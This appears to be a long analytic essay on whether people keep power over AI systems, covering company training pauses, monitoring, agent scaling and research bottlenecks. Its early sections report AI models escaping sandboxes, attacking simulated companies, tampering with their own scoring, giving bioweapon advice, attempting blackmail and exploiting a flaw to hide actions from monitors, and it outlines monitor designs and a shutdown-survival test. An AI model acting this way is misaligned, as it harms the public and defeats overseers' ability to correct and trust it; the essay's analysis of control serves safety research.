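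Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment on how much a model's behaviour depends on its training. Researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. They then tested it in simulations, with another language model acting as the outside world. The model broke out of its simulated test area, attacked simulated outside companies, tampered with its own scoring and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

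The experiment supports the modest claim because it suggests that training shapes how a model uses its abilities. It also shows how fragile trained obedience is. During an overhaul last spring, Anthropic found problems ranging from broken tasks to openings for cheating in over 10% of the environments it was using. Anthropic later assessed its own models' break-ins and admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned of misalignment that severe. If a developer can't reliably tell whether a model is obedient, good behaviour so far is limited evidence about the next model.

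### Narayanan and Kapoor on capability and power

Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), make the best-known general case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that "superintelligence" is an incoherent idea because it confuses capability, which is what a system can do, with power, which is the ability to change the world around it. Like Renfrew, they trace human power to the things people made and not to better brains. If they are right, a better AI system is one more tool that makes people more powerful, and it makes sense to compare an AI system with people who have AI systems of their own.

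An AI system can have less power than its abilities would suggest. An accounting agent might be able to move a million dollars, but if the bank accepts its payments only after a manager approves them, the agent has only the power to draft payments. Programmers call this least privilege, which means giving software only the access its job requires. Narayanan and Kapoor list it among many forms of control, along with audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and mathematical proofs that a program behaves as specified. They think people can control AI in these ways without solving the problem of giving it the right values.

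They later made clear that their argument doesn't depend on today's models being weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they were puzzled that interest in their essay rose after GPT-5 disappointed people, since one product release is little evidence about a thesis that covers decades. A 2026 paper they co-wrote, described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposes that developers measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. This gap helps keep people in charge, because a manager who can't rely on an agent has good reason to check its payments.

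The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and calls technical progress on alignment (making systems behave as their makers intend) urgent. The dispute depends largely on whether capability and power stay separate when the capability is getting past controls. Least privilege works against an agent that can't break the software enforcing it, but an agent that is good at finding security flaws can give itself access, as several did in 2026. One that is good at persuasion might talk the manager into approving the payment. Capability and power remain quite distinct for most abilities, such as translation or chemistry, but getting better at hacking or persuasion directly brings more power unless the defenders improve as fast.

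### Agents as stored culture

A different argument is that the systems have nothing in them that would want power. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), a political scientist and a statistician, make this argument in an essay for *The Economist*. In their account, a language model compresses nearly everything people have written into a set of patterns, which it can recombine to produce new text. They reject the ideas that such models are mere parrots or emerging gods.

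The explanation draws on two books. Jacques Barzun distinguished intellect, the knowledge that people have fixed in writing, from the living intelligence that produced it. Albert Lord studied illiterate Yugoslav singers who performed epics of thousands of lines without memorising them, by recombining stock heroes, phrases and scenes, so that every performance was different. A language model does something similar with mathematics, computer code and the rest of what people have written. An agent adds the results of its commands to the text it is generating, so it can try out ideas for a proof, or ways to break into a computer, until one works.

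If so, an agent that defeats specialists at mathematics is drawing on an enormous human inheritance and need not have ambitions of its own, so it could become much more capable without wanting to rule. But Farrell and Shalizi do not find this entirely reassuring, because that inheritance also includes stories about conquerors and rebellious machines. They describe agents as playing roles, and a model may slip from the role of helpful assistant into another. When a version of Claude tried to blackmail people, Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent that had stopped rejoined after another agent posted "GO".

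It may matter little at first whether an agent wants control or is acting out a story in which it does, since the owner of a hijacked machine has lost it either way. But holding on to power would take persistence, and a character that the model can drop from one message to the next seems less likely to pursue a plan for years. Whether role-play can be persistent enough is an open question, and the answer may differ for agents with long-lasting memory.

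### The pauses of 2026

If people hold the power, they should be able to stop the systems when they choose. OpenAI and Anthropic each did so several times in 2026. Pretraining, in the last row below, is the long first stage in which a model learns from text.

| What the company stopped | For how long | Reason given | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: all changes to its RL environments | About a month from April | Faulty environments were arriving faster than staff could check them | Yes |
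| OpenAI: RL training of its newest models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its Astra model had dangerous hacking skills | Yes |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | The company wanted more evidence of safe behaviour first | Yes |
| Anthropic: cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk RL environments | Tests briefly or for some weeks; RL for several weeks in the summer | Break-ins by its models during tests | Tests yes; some RL environments were still paused on 31 August |
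| OpenAI: RL training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days from 20 September | A model used a configuration error to get limited internet access | Yes, on 1 October |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better security and alignment, with no incident behind it | Not yet |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first summer pause, and the company's later *Path to Astra* gives the date the largest run restarted. None of these pauses stopped all of a company's AI work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations in August. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September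 after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

Of the six delays, the current one is the longest with a stated length and the only one that a company describes as purely precautionary. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces the announcement, in which Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. The company has also adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help build its successors, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.

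Each time, the work stopped when the company decided to stop it, and no one has reported a system that resisted. That is good evidence that developers still control the training of their systems. The companies were also willing to use that control even though the pauses were expensive.

The safeguards OpenAI built in the summer show how it controls its models. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the staff on call then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing as the activity it watches. An hour is a short time for people to react, but in that hour a thousand agents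 working at only human speed would do a thousand hours of work, about half a working year. Anthropic's new classifier for its tests blocks a suspicious action before it runs, which seems the better design for software that works this fast.

### Why the pauses are weak evidence about more able systems

A sceptic can accept all of this and still reject the ambitious claim that people will always be able to stop AI systems. The owners chose to pause their systems, which probably had neither a reason to resist nor the ability to. We would expect such pauses to succeed equally well if people could stop AI systems only while the systems were weak.

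OpenAI's September pause in training produced some evidence on the harder question. The company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, in a pilot review earlier in the year, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the exploit, though the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

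The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic don't claim that people will hold the power whatever the systems can do. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, think even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities far exceeded human understanding. They want common limits on how far AI may surpass people. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk depends heavily on how carefully people build AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but that Anthropic's standard is "woefully inadequate" for what is coming.

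It is also unclear whether people would keep using the power they have. Amodei calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. OpenAI complains that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories were meeting similar standards. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments and thinks self-regulation is not enough. People have so far shown that they can stop for a few weeks, but stopping for two years while rivals kept working would be much harder.

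A better experiment would vary the systems' ability by putting successive models in a simulated data centre, telling them that a shutdown was coming, and giving them a task that the shutdown would ruin. If the share of runs in which at least one copy survived stayed near zero as the models improved, that would support the claim that people hold the power whatever the systems can do. If the share rose with each generation, human control would look like a temporary result of the systems' weakness.

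### Giving power away by delegation

The main reply to this view is that systems may never need to take power, because people will hand it over. Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could end in catastrophe even if AI improves only step by step and no system is hostile. They start from the premise that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people some influence even where they have no vote.

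If AI does more and more of the work, firms and states depend less on people. A firm that replaces its staff with agents no longer has to keep them content. A state that raises most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to worry about wage earners, and those companies have more money to influence it. Each decision to delegate may make sense for whoever makes it, and anyone who refuses may lose out to competitors. Eventually, people might still own everything on paper but be unable to change the direction of events.

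*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one route, in which widespread use of AI pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford basic needs. Its remedy is mostly social, since no single system has gone wrong that could obviously be repaired. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios like these assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The criticism is fair, since wars, chip shortages or new laws could interrupt that progress, although the pauses of 2026 were much too short to do so.

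Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to delegate a great deal to AI. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a forum post, interprets Narayanan to mean that AI will make most of the decisions of someone like Tim Cook, the longtime head of Apple, and asks what human brains would then have left to do. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan predicts that most human work will be specifying what AI should do and controlling it. Whether that work would give people real power depends on how well they could do it.

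Programming at Anthropic is the best-measured case so far. According to a Fudan University summary of the company's figures, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its internal programs in May 2026, up from single digits before early 2025. Engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as two years earlier. If both figures cover the same code, people were writing at most about 1.6 times as much as in 2024, so they may be writing as much code as ever. Checking has changed more. Engineers are now responsible for eight times as much code, and if they spend the same hours reviewing it, they spend an eighth as much time on each line.

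Another measure is how much a company would lose by taking work back from AI. UNN reports a METR study which found that AI help makes Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. If so, a company that withdrew AI from its research would lose almost half its speed, which is a strong reason to keep using it while competing with other developers. Developers are also delegating control to AI. OpenAI expects models to drive most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. A company that reached that point could no longer switch off all its models without also switching off the ones that protect it.

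### Facts that would show power had moved

Heavy use of AI systems wouldn't by itself show that people had lost power to them. People use calculators for nearly all arithmetic and have lost no power to them. People lose power by delegating when they can no longer notice a bad decision, or can't reverse one without too great a loss.

Whether staff notice an AI system's mistakes is easy to test. A bank or hospital could mix wrong recommendations in with the system's own and count how many the staff catch. If they catch nine in ten, people are still making the decisions. If they approve the planted errors about as often as the good advice, the system is making the decisions, even if staff formally have the final say. A mild failure of this kind has already happened at Anthropic, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms and left the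 environments in use.

An organisation could test whether people could reverse a decision by switching its AI systems off for a week every year and recording what fails. Governments could track the share of their revenue that comes from taxing wages, since a steep fall would weaken one of the ties that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A law that let AI systems own property would be a more obvious sign that people were losing power, though probably a late one.

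These tests would not show who had gained the power. If an agent runs a company and the shareholders can replace it, the shareholders still hold the power, though it may be concentrated in fewer people than before. Altman and Brockman argue that commercial competition limits this concentration, which is plausible only as long as there are several strong competitors. The AI system would have independent power only if it could keep its position despite its owners' objections. An owner who ordered a pause and then had to cancel it because the business couldn't run without the system would be close to losing control. OpenAI says its 11-day pause ended because the repairs were finished.

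## Whether more copies can do what a better model does

To get better results from its AI systems, a developer can train a better model or run more copies of the one it has. Most of the pauses of 2026 stopped training. If extra copies can do what a better model does, a company could pause training and still get the results of a better model by renting more chips. So could anyone who had downloaded or stolen an existing model's weights. If extra copies can't do this, a pause in training limits what the systems can achieve.

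The retry formula shows that many copies can solve problems that one copy seldom solves, as long as each copy has some chance of success and somebody can check the answers. But it takes experiments to find out how many real problems meet these conditions, and whether copies that cooperate do better than copies that simply try again.

### Splitting a fixed budget among several agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with small teams on six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each working alone and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, a lead agent assigned the work and checked the results.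 In a decentralised team, the agents debated until they agreed. A hybrid team had a lead agent but also let the others exchange some messages directly. One model became unavailable before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark.

| Tasks | One agent's success rate | Best team, compared with one agent | Worst team, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
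| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Finding information across websites | 32% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line computer work | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Fixing bugs in real software | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

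The team figures are relative changes. In financial analysis, for example, the success rate rose from 34.9% for one agent to 63.1% for a centralised team. Across all the benchmarks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average. The small differences in the table mean little, because each model attempted only 20 of the software bugs. The hybrid teams' 2% deficit on those bugs is about two out of 160.

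The researchers read the agents' records to find out why the results differed so much. In Minecraft, a single agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, laying out six blocks of stone and crafting it. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, although only the crafting was necessary. In financial analysis, a single agent worked through its sources one after another and examined none of them in depth. A team could assign one agent to the news, another to the company's official filings and another to its operations, and have the lead agent combine their findings.

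Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results, which suggests that teams start to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks, presumably because coordination takes just as much effort while there is less left to gain. The direction of that effect looks solid, but the 45% figure looks unreliable because it comes from dividing one estimate by another, and the 95% interval for one of the two includes zero. Using one end of that interval puts the cut-off about 0.3 standard deviations below the average single-agent score, and using the other puts it nearly 0.7 above. Office tasks also don't fit the cut-off, since single agents succeeded on 63% of them and decentralised teams still did slightly better.

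The statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in results held back from the fitting (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A simpler version explains 36% using only facts one could know in advance, which are the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents. Measuring how teams coordinate therefore adds only about one percentage point. But the full version picked the best arrangement of agents 87% of the time, against 20% for a random guess.

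The same fit allows a rough comparison between better models and more agents. A model one standard deviation higher on a general index of ability had a success rate about 13 percentage points higher (95% interval 3 to 22). A comparable increase in the number of agents had an estimated effect of 4 points (95% interval −7 to +16). A better model reliably helped, but the effect of more agents depended on the task and was often negative.

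This is weak evidence against using many copies, because the researchers held the total budget fixed, so each agent in a team got fewer steps than an agent working alone. An owner with idle chips can instead run four agents and give each the full number of steps. The experiment does suggest how much more computation this would take, since teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to perform equally well. The teams also had at most four agents, and the independent teams never selected the best of their answers, which is what makes repeated attempts valuable.

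### Naam's ladder of returns

Ramez Naam is sceptical of AI companies' claims, including those about very large groups of agents. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he accepts that more agents get through many problems faster, but he thinks they do much less to make harder problems solvable. He also ranks the possible returns from adding agents.

In the best case, doubling the number of agents more than doubles the output. In the next best case, it exactly doubles the output, as when each agent has its own unrelated job. After that come power laws, in which output grows as the number of agents raised to an exponent smaller than 1. The lower the exponent, the more agents it takes to double the output.

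| Exponent | Agents needed to double the output | Output of 10,000 agents, if one agent produces 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 4 times as many | 100 |
| 0.2 | 32 times as many | 6.3 |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times as many | 2.5 |

Logarithmic returns are lower still. If each tenfold increase in agents adds five points to a test score, 10,000 agents score only 20 points more than one agent. With the lowest returns, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and the score may stop rising. Naam thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams points to these last two patterns, though he says the experiments are imperfect and wishes there were more.

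Repeated attempts should give roughly logarithmic returns. Suppose a copy has about a one in ten chance of solving each of ten problems, a one in a hundred chance on each of another ten, a one in a thousand chance on each of ten more, and so on. Ten attempts at each problem will solve most of the first ten. A hundred will solve most of the next ten as well, and a thousand most of the ten after that. Every tenfold increase in copies adds about ten solved problems, until the only ones left are those the model can't solve at all.

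That picture also puts better models and more copies on the same scale. A model that raised the chance of success tenfold on every hard problem would also add about ten problems, so it would match ten times as many copies of the old one. If better models mostly work like that, enough copies of an old model can replace a better one. If better models mainly make impossible problems possible, no number of old copies will match them. A slow rise in problems solved as agents are added fits either account, as long as all the agents run the same model.

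Naam's charts extrapolate his curves by a factor of ten million, from 100 agents to a billion. Returns probably wouldn't stay the same across that range, because a billion agents would hardly be organised like a hundred, and they might do much worse. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, note that growing firms run into trouble as their lines of communication multiply. Four agents can form 6 pairs, and 10,000 agents can form about 50 million. Xian and colleagues also mention that firms can't replicate good managers. An owner of AI agents can copy the best lead agent as easily as any other, but the copies will tend to make the same mistakes.

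Many of the curves Naam describes are also test scores, which can't rise above 100%. A rise from 90% to 95% may take a much greater gain in ability than a rise from 50% to 55%, so scores can flatten while ability keeps improving steadily. Noah Smith, the economist who published the essay on his blog, wrote in his introduction that he wasn't sure how much the returns to parallel agents matter while the underlying models keep improving so steadily.

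### What growth models assume about AI researchers

Naam mainly disputes the idea that millions of AI researchers would set off an explosion in AI progress. According to him, an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assumes that doubling the effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, if the current level of the software stays the same. By that rule, ten times as many researchers would make progress 24 times as fast.

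A made-up example shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose each software improvement doubles the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run. The first doubling takes a year, and each later one needs 50% more research than the one before. After ten doublings, the chips can run 1,024 times as many researchers, and the next doubling needs about 58 times as much research as the first.

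| Returns to more AI researchers | Speed of research after ten doublings (start = 1) | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 times the progress for each doubling | about 14,000 | a day and a half |
| Twice the progress for each doubling | 1,024 | three weeks |
| Power law with exponent 0.5 | 32 | 1.8 years |
| Logarithmic, each doubling adding 1 | 11 | 5.2 years |

With these numbers, progress speeds up only if the exponent is above about 0.58. None of the people named here uses this exact model, and a different figure for the growing difficulty would change that threshold. But Naam and the modellers disagree by enough that the last step could take a day or five years, depending on who is right.

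Naam's evidence and the growth models may measure different things, however. Naam's evidence is about groups of agents trying to solve harder problems. The growth models are about a whole research field, which can put different people on different experiments, so part of its work belongs on the ladder's second rung. How much of AI research can be divided this way is an empirical question. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* takes a position between the two sides. It argues that automating research will probably still produce a technological explosion, but that the usual case for one is incomplete. The usual models assume that a field can use any amount of research effort at once, so a forecaster also needs to know how quickly technology improves a field's ability to use more effort at once.

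Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The best evidence that the feedback is stronger than Naam thought is a METR study, which found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR compared the current pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025 and put the speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent a further speed-up. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which outsiders would most need to see. Anthropic's agents also became more numerous and more able during that period, so the speed-up doesn't show how much Anthropic would have gained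 just by running more copies of a single model.

### Five models and 68 open problems

Mathematics gives extra copies their best chance of matching a better model, because a computer can check their proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose the conjectures for their interest and apparent difficulty from the 652 still open in August 2026. The models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which software can verify a proof. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

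GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. GPT-5.6 Sol also solved none, even though it costs about half as much per token as Astra, so the same $300 bought roughly twice as many tokens.

Each model tried each problem only once, so the test can't show that the weaker models had no chance. If each of the four had a 25% chance on each of the two problems that Astra solved, all eight attempts would fail about one time in ten. The test shows that a better model solved two problems that the others didn't solve at the same fixed price, but not whether a hundred copies of Sol would have solved them.

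Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and various set-ups. They warn that these runs were unsystematic and don't count as a benchmark score.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

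Astra solved five problems in total for over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run. Eleven times the money therefore bought two and a half times as many solutions, which would put the returns at an exponent of about 0.4 on Naam's ladder. At that rate, doubling the number of solutions takes about six times the money.

The three additional solutions each cost more than $300, so the larger budget per attempt probably mattered at least as much as the number of attempts. A thousand more attempts capped at $300 each might have found none of them. Repeated attempts also helped, since Astra solved problems 548 and 571 in only one of three tries each. These figures aren't enough to separate the two effects.

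Astra's successes cluster on particular problems. It succeeded in 14 of the 192 attempts in the table, or about 7%. If it had the same 7% chance on every problem, the probability of 172 straight failures on the 56 problems it never solved would be about two in a million. So Astra's chance of success differs greatly from problem to problem, as in the invented example of a model that always solves the same two problems. Astra may still have a small chance on some of the 56. If its chance were the same on all of them, 172 failures would put it below about 1.7%. With a 1% chance, a hundred attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and at $300 an attempt they would cost $30,000 a problem.

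Copies of Astra sometimes found different routes to the same answer. In Adamczewski and Bloom's first judgment, the four proofs of problem 126 contain three distinct arguments, and so do the six disproofs of problem 74. The two disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same. Some variety among copies makes repeated attempts worthwhile, and these few cases suggest that Astra's copies vary more than their identical weights might imply.

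Organising agents into a group has helped less. The agent software in this test lets a model delegate parts of its work to other agents. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in an earlier project, on a different collection of open conjectures, the same software made no difference to accuracy compared with a basic agent. They kept it in case future models could use it better.

A model may also find a correct proof but run out of money while translating it into Lean for a computer to check. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model's 18-page proof of another Erdős problem became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. Copies can divide such work well because a checker can verify each part separately, so extra copies might help a good deal with translation even if they add little to the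 search for ideas.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October. Many of them came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Epoch lists these outside solutions for context, without a common budget, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 5 to 17 came from a better model and how much from more computing.

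Some solutions that people credit to a better model may owe more to somebody asking a model for them. In August OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten well-known open problems. One result was a proof that there are groups, in the algebraic sense, that finite permutations can't approximate. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a report that both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable afterwards proved this in ordinary chat sessions. The people who asked them already knew that a solution existed, which is an advantage when choosing where to spend effort. But the case shows that an older model may have failed to produce a result only because nobody had tried it on the problem.

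### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents, working at the same time for 88 hours, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each.

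The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so it can't award the prize before late 2028. Until then, the result is best treated as OpenAI's claim. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI couldn't rule out that the run had benefited from a researcher's private data in Codex, its programming tool. If it did, part of the credit belongs to a human mathematician, and the run is weaker evidence about agents.

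Suppose that the proof is correct and that the agents found it themselves. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours did 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about a hundred years. If the work divided perfectly, using ten thousand agents cut that time to less than four days. But Naam points out that the number of agents shows only how many AI researchers OpenAI ran, and that somebody would still have to measure what the additional ones contributed. We can't tell from one run with one team size whether a hundred agents would have finished in the same 88 hours, in a month, or never.

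*Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, gives a more hopeful view of large groups. It compares them to longer thinking, as another way to turn more computing into better results, at least up to a point. Large groups could also get around the limit on how much text one copy can take into account at once, because different copies can hold different parts of a problem. But then no agent sees everything, and the messages between agents leave things out, as Kim and colleagues saw in their experiments.

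OpenAI has also begun to train models for this kind of work. Noam Brown, who works on it, told interviewers that the company's models now sometimes train alongside other agents. He said they have tools to message each other and are encouraged to reach goals together, but that this training is very difficult. In June 2025 he had compared the AIs of the day to cavemen because they worked in isolation. Kim and colleagues tested models from that period, so their results may understate what teams of newer models can do.

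Training models to cooperate makes it harder to tell what adding copies achieves by itself. A model that has learned to divide work and use other agents' findings has different weights from one that hasn't, so it is a better model in at least one respect. If 10,000 copies of it succeed where 10,000 copies of an older model would fail, the success depends on both the copies and the training. This fits the multiplier view, because cooperation is one of the abilities that adding copies multiplies.

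### Varying the model and the number of copies separately

Testing several models, each with several different numbers of copies, on the same problems would settle whether more copies can do what a better model does. Adamczewski and Bloom call for part of this experiment, a systematic study of how the number of solutions increases with the budget for each attempt and the number of attempts. The study also has to include weaker models, because nobody can tell from Astra's results how many copies of Sol would match Astra.

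A full version might use GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of each. At every size, the researchers would compare three ways of using the same total budget: copies working separately, copies exchanging messages, and a single copy using all of it. Lean would check every answer, and the researchers would record how many problems each arrangement solved and which ones.

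A small part of this is affordable now. At $300 an attempt, a thousand attempts by Sol on each of the two problems that Astra solved every time would cost $600,000, a little under three times what Epoch spent on Astra. Epoch says that none of the models it has tested were trained on data from after June 2026, when these problems were still unsolved, so Sol couldn't have memorised the answers.

If Sol failed all thousand attempts at problem 74, its chance on a single attempt would almost certainly be below 0.3%. If it succeeded ten times, about 70 copies of Sol would have an even chance of solving the problem and would cost about $21,000. Astra's six successes on it cost $159 on average. Using copies of Sol in place of Astra would then cost well over a hundred times as much, which a large company could afford for a few important problems but not for everyday work.

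Running the whole grid would show whether that rate of exchange holds generally. If a few hundred copies of Sol solved most of what one copy of Astra solves, a developer that paused training would still gain from each new data centre, and the makers of older models with downloadable weights would have more reason to worry about who runs many copies of them. If Sol's results stopped improving between 100 and 1,000 copies, with the same problems still unsolved, the limit would be the model's ability, which would support the multiplier view. Comparing the three arrangements would also test whether cooperation creates an ability that no single copy has.

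The researchers would then have to repeat the grid on work that a computer can't mark, such as planning a company's next year or judging which research question is worth a year's effort. Experts would have to mark the answers without knowing which arrangement produced each one. Extra copies will probably help much less on this work, because nobody can easily pick the one good plan out of a thousand.

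## How much of the speed reaches results in the world

A drug company whose AI designs a molecule in an hour instead of a month still has to wait for cells to grow and patients to respond. These steps are bottlenecks that limit the whole project, because faster or more numerous minds cannot shorten them. If most work contains long bottlenecks, systems that think many times faster than people will speed up results by much less, which would help explain their small effect on the world so far.

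### Amdahl's law

The rule for such cases comes from computing. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors speeds up only those parts of a program that the processors can share. If *f* is the share of the original time that gets faster and *s* is how many times faster it gets, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 80 go to thinking and 20 to waiting for results. Thinking ten times faster cuts the 80 days to 8, so the project takes 28 days and runs 3.6 times as fast. Infinitely fast thinking would still leave the 20 days of waiting, so the project could never run more than five times as fast.

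| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Better thinking can also shorten the waiting time, which is fixed in the formula. If the 20 days consist of ten two-day experiments, a better scientist might need only five of them. A scientist with more money could run all ten at once, but then no experiment could build on the results of another.

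### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, *Wired*'s founding executive editor Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because it lacks the necessary data. Getting that data takes experiments, which are limited by the speed of a cell's metabolism. He adds that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

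Simulating a cell can be faster than growing one, but Kelly argues that a simulation runs faster than its subject only because it leaves something out, and that researchers have to check what it left out against the real thing, in calendar time. He agrees that simulations help researchers pick the most promising experiments and that AI will speed up discovery significantly, but not that the results would come instantly.

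His remark about physicists goes too far, since clever people do find new things in old data. His argument also applies less to fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, and AI systems have made their most striking advances in those fields. But it does apply to AI research itself. He thinks building a smarter mind takes experiments and failures as well as thought, so a system can't produce a better successor by thought alone.

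### The economists' weak links

Economists make a similar argument about production. In 1993 Michael Kremer argued that when every part of a product has to work, doing one part very well adds little if another is done poorly. He named this theory after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Charles Jones and others have since applied this "weak link" reasoning to automation and concluded that even fully automating some tasks brings a limited gain if people still have to do the rest at their old pace.

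The size of the gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. At zero, extra units of one input are useless without more of the other, like bicycle frames without wheels. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on software developers to estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next.

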